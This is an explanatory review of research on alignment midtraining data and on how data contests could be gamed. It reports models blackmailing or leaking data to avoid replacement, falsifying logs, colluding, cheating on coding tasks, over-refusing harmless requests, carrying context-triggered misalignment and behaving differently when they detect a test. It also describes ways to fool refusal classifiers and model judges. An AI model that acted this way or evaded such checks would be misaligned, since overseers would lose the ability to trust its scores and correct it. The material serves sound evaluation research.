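OpenAI tested these documents on a stronger model that reasons in writing before it answers, similar to its o4-mini from 2025. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. A second trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third trained on neither set. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. This included no safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

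On the original two-option questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the Textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned option more often than the original study's models had. The harm from the misaligned documents tended to fade during post-training.

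Seven chat tests were less similar to the documents. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception, and another measured compliance with the company's published rules for its models. On five of the seven, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a test in which it could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in situations with difficult trade-offs. On these two tests, both models scored substantially better than the model trained on neither kind of document.

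Stories about badly behaved AI systems therefore sometimes improved behaviour. OpenAI suggested, as mentioned earlier, that the documents made alignment more prominent to the model. A model that has read about alignment failures may then learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and receives rewards. Scores on every chat test except the blackmail one did rise during that stage, even though the tasks were about mathematics, code and reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the documents made the models better at noticing a test, which OpenAI did not check.

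In the agentic tests, the models worked through tasks in several steps. Some tests measured whether they would secretly break rules, and others gave them coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on the aligned documents did best on two tests, one about collusion between agents and one about falsifying logs, but worst on a test about checking long documents.

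OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. They used one collection of documents at one point in training, and 340 million tokens may not have been enough. But that amount was enough to make the models score differently on the original questions, so an organiser who used only those questions would have concluded that the aligned documents worked.

### A charter that gave way to 164 examples

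Baines and colleagues studied what happens when later training supports, ignores or contradicts the documents. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The Charter documents describe clerks who follow seven rules about which crews qualify and which take precedence. For example, a crew must be skilled enough for the voyage, and crews with fewer voyages that year go first. None of the rules concerns cost. The Coin documents describe clerks who always choose the cheapest crew.

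As reported earlier, the Charter and Coin models practised on the same examples, in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the Charter model followed the Charter in 90% of cases, while the Coin model chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The same practice had therefore led to nearly opposite behaviour, which is the result supporters of midtraining hope for.

The 164 contradictory examples cut the Charter model's figure to 13% but hardly changed its answers in conversation. The Coin model was somewhat more resistant to examples that contradicted its own documents, and still chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases. The contradictory examples also made the Charter model choose the Charter's crew less often the more it cost, while a model without those examples kept choosing it.

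Another experiment removed the conflict. Every example followed the Charter, but only five of its seven rules determined which crew to choose. A comparison model trained without the Charter documents learned those five rules from the examples just as well. On the other two rules, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing a clerk applying them.

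Transfer was even weaker with an invented version of Python. After midtraining on documents about its unusual rules, the models were trained on coding examples that used some of them. During this training, the models' use of the remaining rules declined.

The effect of the Charter documents also depended on the training method. They raised the rate of Charter-following by 34% when a model learned the task by imitating examples, but by only 8% when it learned the same task through reinforcement learning. In a version that let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

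These experiments mostly used one training run per condition, and the task was simple and artificial. A value such as honesty, which is discussed at length in ordinary text, may be harder to change than rules about imaginary crews. The smallest model in the study, with 4 billion parameters, didn't respond to the documents at any amount tested, up to 50 million tokens. An organiser who uses a very small model to save money may therefore find no differences to measure.

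### Training that carried over to different tests

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for real transfer. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. In a simple demonstration, the researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and a second copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper items. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

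Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage a calm attitude to replacement. They trained two models with 32 billion parameters on documents about the spec and short conversations that followed it. In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent, found out that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking company data. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, averaged over four training runs. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but no documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone was also much less effective than combining them with the conversations.

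With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to do equally well. But one of the models reached almost zero without any documents, given enough conversations that included reasoning.

The way the spec presented its rules also mattered. A spec with only rules led one model to reinterpret its policies as an excuse for harm in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding a similar amount of detail about the rules reduced it to 12%.

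The email test differs greatly in format from the training conversations, since the model has to use tools and discover the threat itself. It is closer in subject, because the spec covers the motive that the test provokes. An entrant who knew only that a contest would test reactions to replacement could target it in the same way. Here, though, the targeting would improve behaviour in a realistic task, which is what an organiser wants.

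Kutasov and colleagues made the most direct comparison between training close to a test and training on principles. As reported earlier, training on scenarios built like the test and training on conversations about a user's dilemma led to equally good test results, but only the conversations improved results on the broader audit. In both cases, results also depended on how the researchers wrote the examples. Training on about 10,000 test-like scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values.

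The most important step in writing the advice conversations was the last one, in which a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

Anthropic's released models show a similar gap between the test and other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never committed blackmail in the test. In situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

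Kutasov and colleagues also tried text that a data contest would accept. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, followed by ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to resemble the test. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, the researchers tried many versions of their data and judged them by the blackmail tests, so selection may explain part of the best version's score.

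Animal welfare is a useful subject for such experiments because ordinary safety training includes little about it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 open-ended questions about animals, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%. In a related experiment, a model trained on documents about animals scored higher on a short test of compassion for humans than a model trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. This difference persisted after a round of unrelated training.

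The advantage on the animal test disappeared after training on unrelated instructions and answers. The scores were 48% and 42% after 2,500 examples, and both were about 52% after 5,000. The original comparison was also uneven, since the first copy learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million. The researchers developed the test alongside the documents, so the documents may have matched the test unusually well.

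Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. When other models wrote the documents from the same templates, scores were 8 to 9 points lower. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini wrote better training data, but a grader that gives higher scores to its own style could produce the same difference. If so, an entrant who knew which model did the grading could raise their score by using it to write their submission.

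### What separates the results

The effects are generally largest on tests that resemble the training documents. But similarity between the tests and the documents can't alone explain why Li and colleagues found large improvements in an agent while OpenAI found no consistent improvements.

The training after the documents explains more. Li and colleagues followed their documents with conversations that demonstrated the same principles, and Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. In OpenAI's experiment, later training neither demonstrated nor contradicted what the documents taught. In the Charter experiment, a few contradictory examples reversed the effect.

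Unrelated training doesn't always erase the effect of documents. Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw their effect disappear after far less training. They suspect that the order of training matters, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from a base model. The test may matter too, since a model's choices between two options could be more stable than its tendency to write compassionate answers.

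The choice of tests may also make the two companies' findings look more contradictory than they are. Much of the positive evidence from Anthropic comes from one family of scenarios, in which an AI agent faces replacement or an obstacle to its goal and can respond with blackmail or sabotage. OpenAI's version of the blackmail scenario was the only one of the seven chat tests on which the aligned documents did better than the misaligned ones.

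Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of their success to explaining why an action is right. Explanations alone don't seem to be enough, because the documents OpenAI used also explain the AI's choices. Data quality could explain part of the difference. The Anthropic researchers repeatedly revised their data, while Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents, mostly with small models. No study has varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would train a model on Tice and colleagues' documents, add conversations that demonstrate the same behaviour, and test it as an agent.

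Until someone does this, an organiser has to treat post-training as part of the test. If post-training demonstrates all the behaviour the contest measures, good and bad submissions may look alike, as happened with the five demonstrated Charter rules. If it contradicts that behaviour, it may erase the effect of a good submission. Demonstrating some of the desired behaviour and testing the rest gives the submitted documents a chance to affect the results.

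## Surface refusals and tuning to known behavioural probes

Tests that count refusals of harmful requests are easy to run, and a contest over alignment data would probably include one. But the organiser has to decide what counts as a refusal, and an entrant who knows how the scoring works can write data that teach a model to produce responses that score as refusals.

### How a scorer recognises a refusal

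*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common methods for grading replies. A keyword search looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort replies. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that grades replies according to written instructions.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared such scorers with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. A keyword search with 31 phrases agreed with the human labels in 77.5% of cases. It was usually right when it reported a refusal, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because they were worded indirectly. A model fine-tuned to detect refusals reached 90% agreement, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as a judge, reached 94%. In a data contest, a keyword search would penalise an entry whose model declines tactfully and suggests an alternative, and would reward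 one whose model starts every reply with "I'm sorry", even if the model then helps.

Classifiers can learn the same shortcut from their own training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two datasets that developers use to train safety classifiers. One of them, WildGuardMix, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". Nothing in these examples trains a classifier to check whether harmful text follows the refusal phrase. The researchers added each of three refusal sentences separately to 282 harmful replies, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. For 38% of the replies, at least one of these sentences changed the verdict of WildGuard, a classifier trained on this dataset, from harmful to harmless. Unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France, did so for less than 1%. For two classifiers trained on data with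 more varied safe replies, refusal sentences changed the verdict for about 5% of replies, close to the rates for unrelated sentences.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard's refusal labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of ordinary replies, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. An organiser relying on this figure alone might trust the classifier too much, because an entrant can write training data that produce replies unlike those in the validation set.

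Model judges vary widely in how often a surface refusal changes their verdicts. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, gave eight scorers the same replies with and without an added sentence or short passage. Adding a brief refusal before unchanged harmful text reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Much of the weakness came from the grading instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, the rate fell to 1.7%. The original instructions had already warned about refusals followed by harmful detail, so a warning alone wasn't enough. The experiment cost less than $10, so an organiser could easily repeat it before choosing a judge.

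A reply's style can affect whether a classifier detects harm, even without an added refusal. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies in different styles while keeping their meaning. When replies were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful replies missed rose by 24 percentage points for one classifier and 20 for another, although human judgements hardly changed. Since many documents for alignment midtraining are stories, a model trained on them might pick up a narrative style and seem safer because of it. Post-training on ordinary conversations would probably reduce this problem.

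### Refusals that depend on the opening words

A model may have to learn very little to pass a refusal test. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested early open models on 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a reply that opens this way usually continues as a refusal.

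The safety-trained version of Llama 2 began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues compared the token-by-token predictions of this model and a Gemma model with those of their base versions. The differences were largest in the first few tokens of a reply and much smaller after that, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. Once a reply has started as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. They prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the prediction, which determines how much training changes the model, is smaller than a constant times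 √(2ε). In tests on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but stayed well short of 1, so for real models the proof describes only a tendency.

Midtraining data can also determine how a model continues from an opening word. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) showed this with mathematics problems in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. In the midtraining data of the open model Olmo 3, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". Starting the base model's reply with a line break and "Okay" raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% that a version trained with reinforcement learning reached without this help.

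The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of midtraining data and repeated the training. Replies that began with "Chicken" reached 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% with the unedited data. In a separate case study, they found that different openings led to different patterns of refusal and compliance, which corresponded to different types of training data. An entrant could therefore submit text that links a certain opening to refusal, and a short round of post-training that makes this opening more common would then make the model refuse more often.

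Later work suggests that shallowness depends on how developers train a model. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a model learned to reason about safety before answering. After this training, its predictions differed from the base model's throughout its replies to safety prompts, but hardly at all on general ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages. This suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, averaged over three models.

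*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal state became easier to detect as a harmful reply grew longer. A model may therefore register harm well past the opening of its reply and still continue.

An organiser has both the base model and the model trained on each submission, so it can make the same token-by-token comparison. A submission that only teaches an opening phrase should cause large differences at the start of a reply and small ones later. Large differences throughout are harder to interpret, because a change in writing style could also produce them.

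### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A model can also learn to react to alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, with the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

*XSTest* (2023), an early test for surface refusals, has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts. A Mistral model fully refused 0.8% of them, but 9.6% when its developers' safety instructions preceded the conversation.

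Later tests are larger or more varied. *OR-Bench* (2024) used a language model to turn harmful prompts into safe ones that a cautious model might still reject. The instructions ruled out words that obviously signal harm, such as "illegal", or safety, such as "ethical", so that models couldn't sort the prompts by them. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) contains 580 prompts, 340 of them safe, and adds a second test with multi-turn conversations. A model can fail this test by ignoring an earlier message that makes the request harmless.

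Over-refusal can start in the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines how harmless details in harmful training requests can become triggers for refusal. For example, a model trained to refuse a request about poisoning a neighbour's dog at a barbecue may learn to associate refusal with barbecues as well as poison. To find such triggers, the researchers had a language model remove the harmful part of each request and keep the rest, then checked that GPT-4o would answer what remained. An organiser could do the same with the harmful requests in each submission to produce an over-refusal test specific to that submission, which the entrant could not have seen in advance.

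Counting refusals of both kinds of request makes it possible to separate greater caution from better judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, do this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two numbers then describe the model:

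- Discriminability, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is higher when the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better.
- The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is lower when the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The following invented figures compare two entries with a model trained on unrelated text.

| | Comparison model | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 70% | 95% | 85% |
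| Harmless requests refused | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

On a test with only harmful requests, Entry A would win by 10 points. But its model has mostly become more likely to refuse, while Entry B's has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the method to 13 models under many system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. Discriminability differed greatly between models. The prompts changed it only slightly but had a larger effect on the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompts emphasised refusal than when they emphasised answering, and clearer instructions increased refusals without reliably improving discriminability. Training data can change a model more deeply than a prompt can, but a submission made up mainly of refusals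 could well have a similar effect.

Adding reasoning to the safety examples seems to help. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. When the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was trained on plain answers, it refused 36% of the safe XSTest prompts. When the safety examples also included reasoning before the decision, it refused only 0.8%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a separate test fell from 31% to 8%. The benefit was much smaller in Llama 3.1, where over-refusal fell from 60% to 43%. The researchers counted over-refusals by matching phrases, which may have missed some unusually worded refusals.

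An entrant can also target XSTest, the over-refusal test, because it is public. A few hundred documents about killing Python processes and similar harmless subjects would improve a model's score. The organiser needs new pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share alarming words, so that no rule based on those words alone can get both right.

### Tests that a model can answer without the question

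Fixed multiple-choice questions are another kind of probe, and their options can contain unintended hints. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness, asks about common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice version offered one correct answer and several incorrect ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that some of the incorrect options were paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. It introduces a version with only two options per question.

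The new version also has hints. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a simple statistical classifier six features of each answer, including its length, hedging and use of negation. The classifier never saw the questions and had no knowledge of the subject, but it identified true and false answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Negation was the most useful feature, which makes sense in a test about misconceptions, where the true answer is often "No". According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

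A language model can find more patterns than these six. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on half of the two-option questions, showing it only the options. It chose correctly on 83% of the other half.

The problem may be worse when a language model writes the options. The same method reached 39% on MMLU, which draws partly on human exams, but 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model. This matters for alignment tests such as the one by Tice and colleagues, which a language model also wrote.

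These figures show what a model could do with such hints, but models may not use them when they also see the question. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, which left 476 of the original 790 and reduced their classifier's accuracy to 52%. The ranking of 14 open models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.915), so the hints probably hadn't distorted it much.

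But those models weren't competing in a contest that rewarded using the hints. Training on the test can teach a model to use them. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA, then tested them on new questions with the pattern reversed, so that the false answers looked like typical true ones. A classifier built on a small Llama model was right only 27% of the time, compared with 45% when it was trained on the cleaned questions instead. An entrant who trained on the original questions, or on documents that copied their style, could produce the same weakness without noticing, because the public score would go up.

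An organiser can run a similar options-only check on its own questions before the contest. It can also remove the options and have models write their own answers. Chandak and colleagues did this, using another model to judge whether each answer matched a reference answer. On a mathematics test, even a small matching model's grades agreed almost perfectly with the true results, while multiple-choice scores agreed poorly. Alignment questions are harder to grade this way because a good answer to a dilemma can take many forms. The organiser would need a judge with a detailed rubric, and would have to check that judge for the weaknesses described above.

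### Questionnaires with an obvious good answer

Personality questionnaires reveal the desirable answer in a different way. The better-looking response to an item such as "I am easily upset" is obvious to most people, and language models can identify it too. *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) varied how many survey items a model received at once. More items made it clearer that the questions formed a personality test, and the models' answers moved towards traits that people admire, such as low neuroticism. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores.

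The models did this without any training for the survey. An entrant who adds interviews with calm, cooperative AI systems to the training data would make the desirable answers even more likely. The lower Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores that Tice and colleagues found could therefore reflect either a change in disposition or just better knowledge of how an admirable AI describes itself. A model's behaviour when nobody asks about its character is better evidence of its disposition, as the Charter experiment showed.

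### Good behaviour that depends on the context

A model can answer every standard question honestly and harmlessly and still behave badly elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding good examples to narrow training on bad behaviour stops that behaviour from spreading to unrelated subjects.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, along with versions that mentioned the sea or fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, and its TruthfulQA score didn't fall. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when the user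 was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip.

The effect was larger with computer code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the instructions asked it to format its answers as a Python string, which made them resemble the coding examples, 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. These models could pass the standard test but still misbehaved when the prompt contained hints of code.

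An average over standard prompts misses this because the average depends on how often the trigger appears in the test. If a share p of the prompts contain the trigger and the model misbehaves in a share r of those, the average rate is p × r. With r at 22.3% and the trigger in 2 of 200 prompts, the expected rate is about 0.2%, and the test has a 60% chance of showing no misbehaviour. If none of the prompts contain the trigger, adding more prompts without it won't help. Averages can also hide differences between questions. For some questions, the rate of misaligned answers went down as the share of insecure code rose, even though the overall rate went up.

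Most submissions to an alignment contest would contain good behaviour, so the direct risk is smaller than in these experiments. The risk would be greater for a submission with many cautionary stories about badly behaved AI systems. Good behaviour might also depend on context in the same way. A model trained on the midnight shutdown stories might accept shutdown when the prompt reads like one of them but resist it when the prompt reads like a routine maintenance log.

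The organiser can look for this because it has the training data. It can identify the settings, names and formats that are common in a submission, then write matched pairs of test prompts with and without them, like the pairs with the road trip and the fishing trip. If the scores differ greatly, the behaviour is tied to those features. Guessing which features matter is hard, because they can be unrelated to the subject of the questions, as the request for a Python string was. Open-ended audits, in which another model tries many situations, may find triggers that the organiser didn't think of.

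### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour can depend on whether it detects that it is probably being tested. This detection is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would score well in any contest where the tests are easy to detect.

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models directly. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so 0.83 is probably too low for the best current ones. The results also show only that a model can recognise a test when asked, not that it thinks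 about whether it is being tested while working.

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks that a situation looks artificial, but this misses cases where the model recognises the test without mentioning it. The best evidence comes from changing whether the model recognises the test and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) reports an experiment that has much in common with a data contest. The researchers trained a model on documents that described it as adding type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during tests but not in real use. They then gave it practice in adding type hints during tests. Afterwards, the model added them more often when the situation looked like a test. When the researchers adjusted its internal activity to suppress evaluation awareness,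 it behaved more as it would in real use. The documents alone did not produce the whole effect, but the experiment shows that training that includes documents about testing can lead a model to behave differently in tests.

Documents for alignment midtraining often describe such tests. One example that OpenAI printed from the collection by Tice and colleagues is a news feature about a controlled study of an AI monitor. A model trained on thousands of documents like this could learn that a story about a security flaw and an unsupervised AI usually turns out to be an experiment. It might then choose the approved action because it predicts that it will be graded. This could also be why aligned and misaligned documents both raised some of OpenAI's chat scores, since both describe AI systems in test-like situations.

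The small models in a contest may be worse than larger ones at recognising tests, so their scores could be more trustworthy. But a winning submission might have a different effect on a larger model that does notice the test. To check for this, the organiser could present the same choice in an obvious test format and in realistic records of everyday work. The organiser could also train a comparison model on documents that describe how researchers test AI systems but never say how the systems behaved. If that model improves on the obvious tests as much as the model trained on the winning submission, the winner's gain is weak evidence of better behaviour.

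### When a narrow habit is still a disposition

Some of the behaviour described in this section is genuine. If a model reliably refuses to write threatening letters, however people ask, that is a real tendency, even if it comes from a simple rule. The experiment by Qi and colleagues also supports this view, because when the base model's replies started with an apology, most of what followed was harmless. A submission that made such openings more common for harmful requests would prevent some harm in ordinary use, provided that the model didn't also apologise in response to harmless questions, such as those about Python processes.

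Some studies trace refusals to a small part of a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, argues that these studies support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but don't establish that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

A consistent self-description can matter in a similar way. If a model always tells users that it would accept correction, that is part of its conversational behaviour and may help people understand what its developers intended. The self-description is misleading only when the organiser treats it as evidence of what the model would do outside the conversation.

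The organiser therefore has to decide how broad a disposition to reward, and test across that range. A contest for a customer-service assistant that never uses tools could reasonably award most of its points for behaviour in conversation. If the data will shape autonomous agents, the contest should award few points for refusals and self-descriptions unless the same tendency appears when the model carries out tasks.

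## What happened in past contests over training data

The closest precedent with human entrants is the Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. It mostly tested capabilities, and entrants controlled the training code as well as the data. But the leading teams used standard training software and put most of their effort into choosing data. The organisers scored the models first on public tasks, then on hidden ones.

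### The LLM Efficiency Challenge

*NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' report on the contest of that name. Between July and October 2023, 182 registered teams made 225 submissions. Each team chose a base model from an approved list and had 24 hours to fine-tune it on a single GPU. One track used the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and the other used the larger A100. Entrants could use open datasets or generate data with a language model, though not with ChatGPT or GPT-4.

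The organisers announced the public tasks at the start, which came from well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test for social bias. The hidden tasks stayed secret until submissions closed. They included competition mathematics, summarising chat conversations and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Both sets therefore contained something close to an alignment test. Entrants could send their models to a bot that scored them on part of the public set, and the bot completed more than 700 evaluations.

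For each task, the organisers calculated an entry's win rate, which is roughly the share of other entries it beat. The score for a set of tasks was the geometric mean of the win rates w₁ to wₙ:

score = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

This penalises uneven entries. Win rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.3, while two win rates of 0.5 give 0.5. The public score then counted for one third of the final score and the hidden score for two thirds. An entrant who gained 0.15 on the public tasks through gaming would gain 0.05 overall, and would lose that gain if the hidden score fell by 0.075. An organiser also reran the finalists' data and training code, partly to look for cheating.

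An entry's public score barely predicted its hidden score. The correlation was -0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track. Some entries fell to about chance on some hidden tasks, and neither winner had the highest public score.

*Birbal* (Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh, 2024) describes the winning entry in the 4090 track, which ranked 20th of 57 on the public tasks and then first of the 30 entries that advanced to the hidden tasks. The team limited its use of data from the sources behind the public tests because it knew that hidden tasks would follow. About 30,000 of its roughly 200,000 examples still came from the training sets of benchmarks in the same evaluation suite. Most of the rest came from 463 language tasks, which the team picked from a collection of more than 1,600, and from a set of mathematics problems. The team also entered versions trained on 400,000 and 700,000 examples,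 with fewer passes over the data, but neither got past the public round.

The winner trailed the runner-up on some tests. It answered 63% of MMLU questions correctly, against the runner-up's 69%, and scored 41% against 52% on one part of ETHICS. It led by 61% to 47% on a hidden test of causal reasoning.

Saroufim and colleagues suggest that the correlations may have been low either because entrants overfitted to the public tasks or because the public and hidden tasks measured different skills. Their abstract favours overfitting, but the correlations fit either explanation. Even the chance-level scores are ambiguous, because those models may have done no better before fine-tuning. Testing the base models on the hidden tasks before fine-tuning would help settle this.

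Other features of the contest could have weakened the correlation. Entrants used base models of different strengths, and about 30% of submissions ran out of time and got zero for every unanswered question. A contest in which everyone trains the same model would avoid both problems. Comparing only the best entries could also have weakened the correlation. If it had been 0.3 across all 57 entries in the 4090 track, it would have been only about 0.2 among the best 30, and in a group that small, chance could easily lower it to -0.08.

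So the contest is good evidence that public and hidden rankings can differ greatly, but weaker evidence that gaming was the reason. A near evaluation, with new questions on the public topics, would have helped distinguish the explanations, because only overfitted models would have done worse on it than on the original questions.

### What fixed-recipe contests allow

DataComp, which Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives entrants far less freedom. It concerns models that match images with text. The organisers supply up to 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, and entrants choose which to keep. In a second track, they can also bring in other data. A fixed script trains a model on each entrant's dataset, and the organisers test it on 38 public tasks. The organisers removed near-duplicates of the test images from the pool before releasing it.

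DataComp-LM applies the format to text, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Its organisers left any test questions in the pool because the effect of such overlap was unclear. They published a tool for finding overlap and asked entrants to report how they had handled it. When they removed pages that overlapped with MMLU or HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, from their own best dataset and trained the model again, its scores did not fall. This is reassuring about test questions that happen to be on the web, but an entrant who submitted thousands of rewordings of each question would create far more overlap.

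BabyLM is a contest in training language models on about as much text as a child encounters. In the main tracks of the first edition, which Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues described in 2023, the organisers supplied 10 million or 100 million words, and entrants designed the model and its training. Later editions also let entrants assemble their own text within the same limit. In the first edition, the organisers withheld some tasks until two weeks before the deadline to give entrants less opportunity to overfit, though two weeks is still long enough to retrain a small model.

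| Contest | What entrants control | Overlap with the tests | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Efficiency Challenge | Data, base model and training code | Organisers barred MMLU data and reran finalists' code | Yes, until submissions closed |
| DataComp | Choice of captioned images | Organisers removed near-duplicates of test images from the pool | No |
| DataComp-LM | Choice or mixture of text | Organisers supplied a search tool and asked for disclosure | No |
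| BabyLM, first edition | Model and training, in the main tracks | Organisers supplied the text | Some, until two weeks before the deadline |

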